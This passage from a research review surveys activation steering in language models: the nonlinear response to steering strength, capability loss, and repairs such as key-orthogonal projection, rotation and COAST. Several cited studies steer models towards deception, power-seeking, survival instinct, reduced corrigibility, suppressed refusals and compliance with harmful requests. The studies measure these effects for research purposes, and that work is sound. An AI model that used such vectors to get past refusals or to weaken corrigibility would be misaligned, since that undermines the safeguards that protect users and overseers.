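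Generated text can change even more abruptly than the probability of a single answer. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm and scored the text with a separate emotion classifier. When the strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, a drop of about 6 in log-odds. The experiment tested no strengths in between. GPT-2 always chose its most likely next token, so a small shift in probabilities had no effect until it changed which token was most likely, and every later token was then generated from different preceding text.

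### Curves from concepts that do not overlap

Bigelow and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, go further and study a simplified language model in which concepts cannot overlap at all. Every word belongs to exactly one concept, and each prompt contains words from only one concept. In their toy example, the three concepts are lowercase, capital and Greek letters.

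In this simplified setting, a word is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the prompt, whichever of the concept's words the prompt contains. The network has one freely chosen vector for each prompt and converts it into logits in a single linear step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the trained network reproduces the data's probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words, but the simplification isolates the effect of the coefficient.

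They build the steering vector as a difference of means. Its effect on a word depends on one number:

M = (average log-probability of the word after prompts with the target concept) − (average log-probability after prompts without it).

M is positive for every word in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering with coefficient c multiplies each word's probability by *e* to the power of c × M, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

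Suppose the target concept is joy and contains two words. "Joyful" starts with a probability of 1% and has an M of 2, while "glad" starts at 4% and has an M of 1. All other words share the remaining 95% and have an M of 0.

| Coefficient | "joyful" | "glad" | Both joy words | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 16.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
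| 3 | 69.7% | 13.9% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 6.6% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The vector promotes "glad" throughout, but the probability of "glad" rises and then falls because "joyful" grows faster and takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this is the usual pattern. A word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with the coefficient, so it eventually exceeds the M of almost every word. Only the words with the highest M become more likely throughout, and only those with the lowest become less likely throughout. Words outside the target concept peak at a lower coefficient than words inside it.

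The joy words as a group follow a sigmoid, as the theory predicts for any target concept. In the table, the four steps add about 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 to the log-odds, whereas each step in the logistic curve of Bigelow and colleagues adds the same amount. The steps would be equal if all the joy words had the same M and all the other words shared another. Their size also depends on how likely the prompt made each word before steering. The same vector can therefore have a stronger effect on one input than on another, even if concepts are completely separate.

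In this simplified model, raising the coefficient always raises the total probability of the target concept. Steering also changes the log-odds between any two words by c times the difference in their M, whatever the prompt. The theory therefore explains why responses curve, but not the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found, on which steering has the opposite effect.

The probabilities of other concepts also change, simply because all probabilities must add up to 1. Unless a concept contains a word with the highest or lowest M, its total probability approaches zero as the coefficient becomes very large in either direction. A researcher measuring one of these concepts would see an off-target effect, even though its words have nothing in common with the target's.

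### The cost of a small push and the limit of a large one

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also work out how steering affects general performance. They measure it by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next. Lower values are better. For small coefficients,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × c² × (average variance of M).

A model that predicts its data perfectly has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so any change to its predictions raises it. Near this minimum, the increase has no term proportional to the coefficient c, so very small changes raise cross-entropy only slightly. In the joy example, it rises by about 0.0004 at a coefficient of 0.1 and about 0.0017 at 0.2, roughly four times as much, while the log-odds of the joy words rise almost in proportion to the coefficient. Weak steering can therefore look harmless and stronger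 steering harmful, even though cross-entropy rises smoothly from the start and the vector has not broken anything.

The simplified model leaves out a step that becomes important at large coefficients. Real transformers normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size, before they compute the logits. For example, a stream with only two numbers might be (3, 4) for one prompt and (−3, 4) for another. Adding the vector (1, 0) with a coefficient of 100 gives (103, 4) and (97, 4). Rescaled to a length of 1, both are about (1.00, 0.04), so the difference between the prompts almost vanishes.

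For a full transformer with steering at every token, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the coefficient grows in magnitude, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector and the coefficient's sign. Later layers cannot restore the prompt's influence because each layer's input is normalised, so what the layer adds stays bounded while the steering term keeps growing. Cross-entropy then levels off because stronger steering no longer changes the output.

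This limit may explain why the persona scores in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments returned to 0.5. In their datasets, the persona answers "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the rest. A model whose output no longer depends on the statement gives the same probabilities every time, so the probability of the persona's answer averages 0.5 however strongly the model favours "Yes". A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the model is undecided.

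### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. The prediction about cross-entropy held up best. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around a coefficient of zero and levelled off at large coefficients.

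The researchers plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. This is only a partial test because it leaves out tokens that had already disappeared by 200. But when the researchers steered an early layer, the tokens that came to dominate were often unrelated to the concept. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M will eventually dominate. This held when they steered the last layer but not, in general, when they steered an intermediate one.

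The prediction of a sigmoid for the whole concept was the least reliable. At each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and asked another language model whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were sigmoids. They were cleaner for joy than for lying, less regular in Llama 2 than in other models, and erratic when the edit came in an early layer. For some concepts and layers, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over part of the coefficient range, and the concept appeared less often there.

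Some of the irregularity came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the dose-response curve rose, dipped and rose again. At low coefficients the model wrote words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the early rise. A bend in the curve can therefore come from the measurement rather than the network.

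### Why a judge's score can rise and fall

The original instruction was to check only whether any word related to the concept appeared, even in a nonsensical sentence. Studies that score whole answers often find a different relationship between coefficient and behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used coefficients from 1 to 20 to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours: personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, and matters of style such as capital letters. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

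For most behaviours, the trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined. A minority, mostly in formatting and style, gained from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest coefficients. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. Two models given only a prompt describing the behaviour averaged about 88 for coherence, and 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance. The steering averages appear to include coefficients far above the best one, so they exaggerate the loss for a user who chooses the coefficient carefully.

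How well steering worked depended heavily on the type of behaviour. It scored slightly higher than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviour (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered.

An inverted U can arise from two simpler curves, one rising and one falling. In the earlier example, the probability of the trait rose from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Suppose the share of readable answers at the same coefficients falls from 1.00 to 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.15. If the judge credits only readable answers that show the trait, and the two properties are independent, the score is the product of the two values, or about 0.02, 0.11, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.15. The score drops at the highest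 coefficient even though the tendency towards the trait is still growing.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts separately. The researchers took pairs of prewritten answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite, and calculated how likely the steered model was to produce each. The log-odds of the first answer against the second measure the model's preference for the concept. The total probability of the pair measures what they call utility, since a model that produces nonsense gives little probability to either answer.

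In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference typically changed linearly at small coefficients, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions before levelling off. Preference flattened instead of reversing, which supports the idea that falling text quality lowers the judge's score. The limits of probability can't explain the flattening, because log-odds have no upper limit. Normalisation would produce it, because all the logits stop changing once the steering vector dominates the residual stream.

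Xu and colleagues explain the loss of utility by assuming that ordinary text keeps activations near a limited region of the space, and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves activations away from it. Curves based on this assumption fit their data well, but curves based on other assumptions might too. To separate preference from utility, they also assume that utility is the same for both answers in a pair. The curves had similar shapes when the researchers scaled up a change to some of the model's weights, so the shapes are not specific to adding a vector.

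Text can also break down in more than one way, and a single measure of quality may not detect them all. Jeong used perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. When the strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity increased 125-fold in Llama-3.2-3B, whose text became incoherent. In Gemma-3-1B, perplexity fell because the model kept repeating the same word, which is easy to predict. The joy example also tends towards repetition, since "joyful" has a 90% chance of being the next word at a coefficient of 4.

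The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers treat broken answers. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) describes steering towards gratitude and towards a feeling of lacking control. The measured effect increased steadily with strength, but at the strongest setting only 72% and 77% of the answers were in a form the researchers could score, and they excluded the rest. Counting the excluded answers as failures might have produced a plateau or a decline.

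### Comparisons at a single coefficient

If a vector's effect follows a curve as the coefficient rises, testing one coefficient cannot show whether a change of setting weakened the vector or only shifted the curve. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole curves for six models, both in ordinary chat and as agents using tools over several turns. A vector that suppresses refusals in Qwen2.5-7B reached half its full effect at a coefficient of 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a different vector, the coefficient needed for half the full effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting.

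Earlier work compared steering in the two settings by dividing the effect in one by the effect in the other at a fixed coefficient. Pinto calculated this ratio across the full curves in five cases, and in all five, steering looked stronger in the agent setting at some coefficients and weaker at others. So a vector that seems to fail with a new prompt may still work at a different coefficient. Bigelow and colleagues' model allows for this because anything in the prompt that changes the starting log-odds moves the curve sideways.

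Pinto also found an extreme case of collapse in OLMo-2-7B working as an agent. The response reached 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 but dropped to about zero at 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The standard procedure fitted a falling curve with its midpoint at 37, which implied that the agent needed a much stronger push than the chat model. The coefficient at which the response first passed one half implied that the agent needed a weaker push. Pinto rejected both estimates and excluded the case from the main results.

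### What the shape reveals about entanglement

Nonlinearity alone does not show whether a variable is separable or entangled. Taimeskhanov and colleagues build a model with disjoint concepts, and it still produces sigmoids, rising and falling probabilities, and degradation that grows with the square of the coefficient. At high coefficients its output concentrates on a few words, even though the model has no separate language skills for the vector to damage. Their result about normalisation does not depend on how the network represents concepts, so it would also apply to a transformer that stored its goals completely separately.

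A smooth sigmoid also isn't evidence that a network stores a goal separately. Suppose the direction for a goal overlaps with the direction for formal language, so that adding the goal vector shifts the log-odds of both. Each probability could follow a perfect sigmoid, and we couldn't detect the overlap from the goal's curve alone.

The concepts in this theory also differ from goals. They are sets of words, and the simplified model doesn't have to plan or work around obstacles. The theory shows that a separable variable can respond nonlinearly, but not that real networks have separable goals.

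The coefficient at which the text collapses could be more informative than the shape of the curve, since a network that stores its goal in a slot should work normally near the coefficient that swaps one goal for another. For a plain difference of means, which Bas and Novak used, that coefficient is about 1. Much of the collapse in their study happened far above 1, where the slot hypothesis doesn't predict that the network will work normally.

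If the model's output collapsed at a coefficient near 1, before the behaviour had appeared, that would be harder to reconcile with a separately stored goal. A researcher would still have to rule out a poor steering vector as the cause. Bas and Novak steered a network towards a vegan persona and found that vectors built from more examples kept improving the trait score up to higher coefficients. The network was the same each time, so strong steering is limited at least partly by errors in the vector.

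## How much capability does strong steering cost, and can the loss be avoided?

If a network stores its goal separately, changing the goal should not make the network worse at answering science questions, but strong steering usually does. Most experiments choose a steering strength and then measure the loss of capability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead set a limit on the loss and looked for the most effective steering within it.

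### Steering under a cap on losses

Raj steered four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AIs. Each steering vector was a difference of means, rescaled so that all seven had the same length at a given layer. Raj picked the layer where each vector moved its behaviour most, without looking at any capability test, and then tried coefficients from −2 to 2. At each coefficient, Raj measured accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage).

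Raj set caps on the benchmark loss of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A coefficient was acceptable only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss was within the cap on every benchmark. Raj chose the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other coefficient was both useful and acceptable. With so many settings to choose from, some will look harmless by luck. To catch these, Raj fixed the chosen setting and tested it on new questions about the behaviour and new benchmark questions.

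Raj tested four models on seven behaviours, steering each behaviour in two directions, for a total of 56 cases. With the cap at 1 point, Raj had to set the steering strength to zero in 32 cases. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 still moved the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the cap. With a 3-point cap, 55 settings were nonzero and 40 of them (72.7%) did both. With a 5-point cap, all 56 were nonzero and 43 (76.8%) did both. The effects on behaviour were modest but reliable. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to select the settings and 12.4 on the new ones.

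Raj notes that part of the low figure at 1 point may be statistical. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but the margin of error is about 1 point, so the setting would fail the test roughly half the time. This problem affects the results at 3 and 5 points less.

Raj also tested whether any disturbance of similar size would have moved the behaviour. For each of the 109 settings, Raj made 20 control vectors of each of three kinds:

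- random directions of the same length;
- vectors from the same examples, after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as showing the behaviour;
- random directions scaled until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

Each kind of control had an average effect between −1.1 and 1.4 percentage points in every model. Individual vectors of the second kind could have larger effects, and the real vector clearly beat them in only 72.5% of settings. Random swaps leave a small surplus of pairs pointing one way, and rescaling the short vector to full length magnifies the surplus's effect.

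The third control shows that a push can disturb unrelated predictions just as much without changing the behaviour, so the change in behaviour is not a by-product of general disruption. It does not show whether the behaviour could change without the disruption.

### Losses that the cap missed

The caps covered three multiple-choice benchmarks. Raj tested the settings chosen at the 3-point cap on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model has to work through in writing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, but the test used only 64 problems, and in 42 of the 56 cases the loss was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and by more when the steering was stronger. Some rise is expected, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that any change to a model that predicts its data perfectly raises its cross-entropy, but there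 is no such general explanation for the fall in maths accuracy.

Written answers also changed less predictably than multiple-choice ones. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. Sycophancy responded as intended, with average scores of 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered towards it. Steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score, to 2.51. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or against it. General damage is a more natural explanation for this than a change of trait, because steering against hallucination increased it, though the difference is small.

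These averages leave out the worst failures, because Raj removed prompts whose answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens before judging the rest. This happened with 7 of 24 answers when Raj steered Llama 3.1 against refusal, and with 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination.

Steering also changed behaviours it did not target. Raj steered each behaviour while measuring the other six, at seven depths in each model, for a total of 1,176 measurements. If two vectors pointed in similar directions, steering with one tended to raise the other behaviour, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. Ignoring sign, the correlation between the vectors' overlap and the size of the effect was 0.04. The angle between two vectors therefore weakly predicts whether steering with one will raise or lower the other behaviour, and it barely predicts by how much.

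The depth at which Raj steered mattered more. Steering about 42% of the way through the network moved other behaviours by an average of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at the other depths. In the Llama and Mistral models, 15 of the 21 behaviours also responded best at that depth. An engineer therefore can't count on finding a layer that gives strong control over one behaviour without changing the others.

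### What prompting costs

Some of the loss may come from the behaviour itself rather than the steering method. A model that mentions the sea in every answer will give less relevant answers, whichever method is used. Prompting for the behaviour gives a rough estimate of this part of the loss, because it edits neither activations nor weights.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts. They averaged eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Some activation methods expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but all of those had worse side effects on average.

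The result does not depend much on how the measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and prompting remained unbeaten in this sense in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% of sets on one model and 92% on the other.

Results for five methods on the 9-billion-parameter model show the pattern. The table gives the change in each score from the unsteered model on 50 concepts, with scores running from 0 to 2.

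| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A-PSR learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. Spherical Steering rotates activations towards the target without changing their length. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if it has nothing to do with the question, so its large loss of relevance comes mostly from the model following that instruction. The difference of means lost almost as much relevance as the prompt with less than a third of the effect, and it also lost fluency. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues applied most methods at layer 20 in both models, whereas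 Raj chose a layer for each behaviour.

A prompt can make the network express the concept and still write well. Because a prompt acts by changing activations, the network has internal states that allow both, even though steering with the plain vector fails to reach them. These states don't have to differ from the usual ones in one separate place. A prompt can change thousands of activations in ways that depend on the question, and this could also happen in a network with no separate slot for goals.

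Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. In the 2-billion-parameter model, some vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Because a general effect of small disturbances would not depend on the vector's sign, Yang and colleagues suggest that the concepts and the skills are entangled. The vectors could also have captured something useful from their training examples, such as a tendency to stay on the subject. In that case the entanglement would be in the vectors and not necessarily in the network.

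### Repairing the edit

Several researchers have tried to reduce the damage to capability by changing the form of the edit, which also tests where the damage comes from. If the new edit shifts the behaviour as far as before without the damage, the form of the old edit was the cause, because the network has not changed. Damage that remains after every repair might come from entanglement, or from a fault in the edit that nobody has fixed yet.

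The clearest results concern attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads. A head computes a vector called a query for the current token and a vector called a key for every token it can draw on. The dot product of the query and a key gives that token's score, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering vectors added to the queries instead of the residual stream. Adding a vector r to the query changes the score of a token with key k by an amount proportional to r · k, so r can act only by changing how much the head attends to each token.

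Suppose an attention head relies on two tokens with keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) and gives little attention to a third with key (0, 0). Their scores are 2, 2 and 0, so the first two receive 94% of the attention. The steering vector (−1, 1) changes the scores to 1, −1 and 0, and their share falls to 76%. Both important keys differ from the unimportant one mainly in their first number. Removing the first number from the steering vector leaves (0, 1), which changes the original scores to 3, 1 and 0. The important tokens now receive 96% of the attention, but the first gets more than it did without steering and the second gets less, so the vector still has an effect.

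Luo and colleagues did this in real heads. They ran the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary tasks and found the smallest set of tokens that received 80% of each head's attention. This set usually contained fewer than 30 tokens in a text of about 250. They then found the main directions in which the keys of these tokens differ from those of the other tokens, and removed those directions from the steering vector. They applied this key-orthogonal projection only to the 20% of heads where the vector was likely to divert the most attention.

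They compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored corrigibility and power-seeking from 1 to 4. The last column shows the average score on four benchmarks, which test instruction following, science, common sense and maths. The last row is for Angular Steering, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them.

| Edit | Corrigibility | Power-seeking | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
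| None | 1.94 | 1.83 | 59.6 |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 2.79 | 2.49 | 20.3 |
| Vector added to the queries | 3.22 | 2.55 | 26.6 |
| The same, with key-orthogonal projection | 3.19 | 2.51 | 55.5 |
| Angular Steering | 2.18 | 2.13 | 49.7 |

The projection kept almost all of the effect on both behaviours and removed about seven-eighths of the capability loss. The losses without it are unusually large because Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that changed each behaviour most, regardless of the effect on capability.

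A repair could protect benchmark scores by switching the steering off on benchmark questions. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues steered the model towards power-seeking while it solved 100 maths problems, and scored each answer for both power-seeking and accuracy. The plain vector raised the power-seeking score from 1.15 to 2.50 and cut accuracy from 75% to 53%. With the projection, the score was 2.43 and accuracy was 70%. The errors fit the explanation about attention. One problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, and the model with the plain vector replied that the cost was missing. It wrongly reported missing information in 11% of its answers, compared with 1% with the projection.

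The projection also shortens the vector, so it might have helped only by weakening the steering. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the plain vector by the same amount in the same heads. The effect on truthfulness was nearly identical (64.5, against 64.1 with the projection), but the average of two benchmarks was 36.4 instead of 62.6. They also steered only the high-risk heads and applied the two parts of the vector separately. The part that the projection keeps produced 88% of the full vector's effect and 21% of its damage, while the part it removes produced 20% of the effect and 63% of the damage.

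### Rotation, costly directions and length

A second group of fixes changes how steering moves the activation. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates it within a fixed plane that contains the behaviour's direction. The rotation preserves the activation's length and leaves every dimension outside the plane unchanged. The paper reports strong control with little loss of general ability. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, however, the method lost less capability than plain addition partly because it steered more weakly. It raised corrigibility by 0.24, compared with 1.28 for the vector added to the queries.

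Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, found the same trade-off when they steered models into complying with harmful requests. In Gemma-2-9B, addition succeeded on 30% to 40% of requests but cost 10% to 20% of benchmark performance, while Angular Steering preserved performance and succeeded on fewer than 10%. Their own method, COAST, looks for the least harmful activation that points towards the target to a chosen degree. It estimates the cost of a shift s as

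cost = average of (a · s)² over ordinary activations a,

so a shift is expensive if it lies along directions that the network uses heavily.

Suppose the target is the first of three numbers, and a shift in the second does nine times as much damage as an equal shift in the third. The activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Rotating it directly towards the target until the first number is 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). COAST would instead give about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which has the same length and the same first number but changes the second by only 0.03. The damage from shifts in the last two numbers falls from about 0.16 to 0.07.

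At equal success rates, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% better than that of addition. But Nguyen and colleagues found that direct rotation, which ignores the differences in cost, did almost as well. Averaged over all strengths, COAST and direct rotation differed by at most 0.33 points in accuracy and about 2 points in success rate across four models. Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore seems to come from controlling the angle and length rather than from avoiding high-cost directions. Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their cost and benchmark accuracy, but both change as steering gets stronger, so many other measures of the size of the edit might correlate with accuracy as strongly.

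Preserving the length has its own drawback, because it shrinks the part of the activation outside the target direction. Adding (4, 0) to the activation (0, 3) gives (4, 3), which has length 5. Rotating the activation to the same angle while keeping its length at 3 gives (2.4, 1.8). Both results point equally towards the target, but the rotation reduces the other component from 3 to 1.8.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length were near chance. They then rotated activations to a fixed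 angle and varied the length. At the strongest setting, making the activation 20% longer always gave the lowest perplexity of the four lengths they tried. Longer activations reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept, so that part of the damage came from the length of the edited activation.

Another way to reduce the loss is to steer only where needed, because adding the same vector everywhere overshoots at tokens where the behaviour is already present. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) edit a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary, such as the one between honest and dishonest answers. One version moves the activation to a set position along the honesty direction, which is closer to replacing a value than to adding one.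 In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, with system prompts that encouraged dishonesty or coldness, selective and uniform steering both restored much of the desired behaviour, but selective steering preserved general abilities better and produced less repetition. The set-position version still reduced Llama's capability somewhat when used to steer it towards honesty. Part of the benefit may come from leaving many tokens unedited, so this is weaker evidence than a test that measures the behaviour and the skill in the same answer.

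### The damage that remains

The experiments by Luo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the capability loss remains after a good repair. In the main comparison, the projection cut the loss from 32.9 points to 4.1, leaving about an eighth. At the fixed strength they used to compare groups of heads, it cut the loss from 43.6 points to 10.3, leaving nearly a quarter. In a harder test, the model had to find a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens while following a steered formatting rule. Accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with the plain vector and 88.2% with the projection, so more than a third of the loss remained.

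The remaining capability loss may come from entanglement, but it could have other causes. The projection leaves 80% of heads uncorrected and removes only the main harmful directions, which have to be estimated from examples. The behaviour itself may also reduce capability, as it does when prompting produces it. A direct test would be to prompt the same model to the same level of power-seeking and give it the same maths problems.

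Luo and colleagues also tried to prevent the vector from changing attention at all. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. Steering and normal attention therefore overlap heavily in these heads. But a vector added to the queries can work only through attention, so the overlap may result from where they intervened. An edit elsewhere in the network might not need to change attention in the same way.

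High scores after a repair are also limited evidence that the rest of the network is intact. Raj's settings stayed within a cap on three benchmarks, but maths scores still fell by about 10 points. Luo and colleagues used some GSM8K problems to design the projection, so their maths test was not fully independent, although using only examples from other subjects gave similar results. The benchmarks in these studies consist mostly of short, self-contained problems, so they could miss damage to planning.

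## Which unrelated behaviours change, and in what pattern?

A steering vector can change a model's manners, caution or political opinions while leaving its skills intact. Raj found such effects among seven behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured them across 67 and tried to predict them before steering. A clean change of goal would also alter many behaviours, so the kind of side effect matters more than the number as evidence about whether goals are stored separately.

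### How the measurements work

Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied 67 behaviours that describe how an assistant works, such as how thorough or empathetic it is, whether it uses analogies, whether it adds security checks to code, and how readily it refuses risky requests. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured the behaviours whose vectors they dropped, as possible side effects of the others.

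Many behaviours appear only in response to certain kinds of prompt, so the researchers used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests on the border of harmful. For each vector, they found the widest range of coefficients in which the text stayed coherent, judged by perplexity and repetitiveness. They then sampled four answers to every prompt at each of five coefficients in that range, which gave about 128,000 answers per model across all vectors. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

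The 20 scores for a prompt give a slope for each measured behaviour. Ong and colleagues averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts and calculated

side effect = (average slope) × (width of the coefficient range).

Suppose steering towards initiative raises the score for giving examples by 20 points per unit of coefficient, and the coefficient ranges from −0.02 to 0.02. The side effect is then 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 points between the strongest push away from initiative and the strongest push towards it. Steering in only one direction from zero would produce about half that effect.

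After correction for the number of tests, 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen showed a side effect. On average, a vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the design could detect. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. That control covered few cases, but the difference is large enough to rule out general disturbance as the main cause.

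The dose-response curves were nearly straight. A test for curvature rejected a straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and allowing a curve improved the fit only slightly. Side effects are therefore common at strengths well below those at which text collapses.

All these scores depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked a sample of answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 prominent behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings reached the target correlation of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

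### One main axis

The results form a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Much of the table follows a simple rule, in which each entry is one number for its row multiplied by one number for its column. Suppose two vectors have row numbers of 2 and −1, and three measured behaviours have column numbers of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The first vector then has effects of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6, and the second has the same pattern of effects at half the size and with opposite signs (−0.4, −0.1 and 0.3).

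In all three models, one such pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variance. At one end the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains background, and at the other it writes punchy copy and answers only what the user asked. A vector's row number correlated closely with how much the vector lengthened the answers.

The vectors seem to change how much the model elaborates, in content as well as in word count. Correcting every score for answer length did not remove this axis. If the judge had created the axis by giving long answers high marks for everything, a similarly strong pattern would probably appear in answers from the unsteered models, but there the strongest pattern among the 67 scores accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance.

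To estimate how many patterns the whole table contains, Ong and colleagues used the participation ratio:

effective dimensions = (sum of the patterns' variances)² / (sum of their squared variances).

The number of effective dimensions is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. Five equally strong patterns give 5² / 5 = 5 effective dimensions, while three patterns with variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100 / 66, or about 1.5, because one dominates. The hundreds of side effects mostly follow a handful of patterns. With all the measured behaviours on the same scale, the tables had 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when the entries were shuffled.

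For 43% to 50% of the significant side effects, most of the effect remained after the researchers subtracted the main axis from the table. These remainders are small, with a median of 0.08 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.13 to 0.14 in the other models, close to the limit of detection. They matter most for safety, because in the two Gemma models the axis accounted for less than half of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours. An engineer who corrected only for elaboration would therefore miss much of what steering does to those behaviours.

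### Effects that reverse when the roles are swapped

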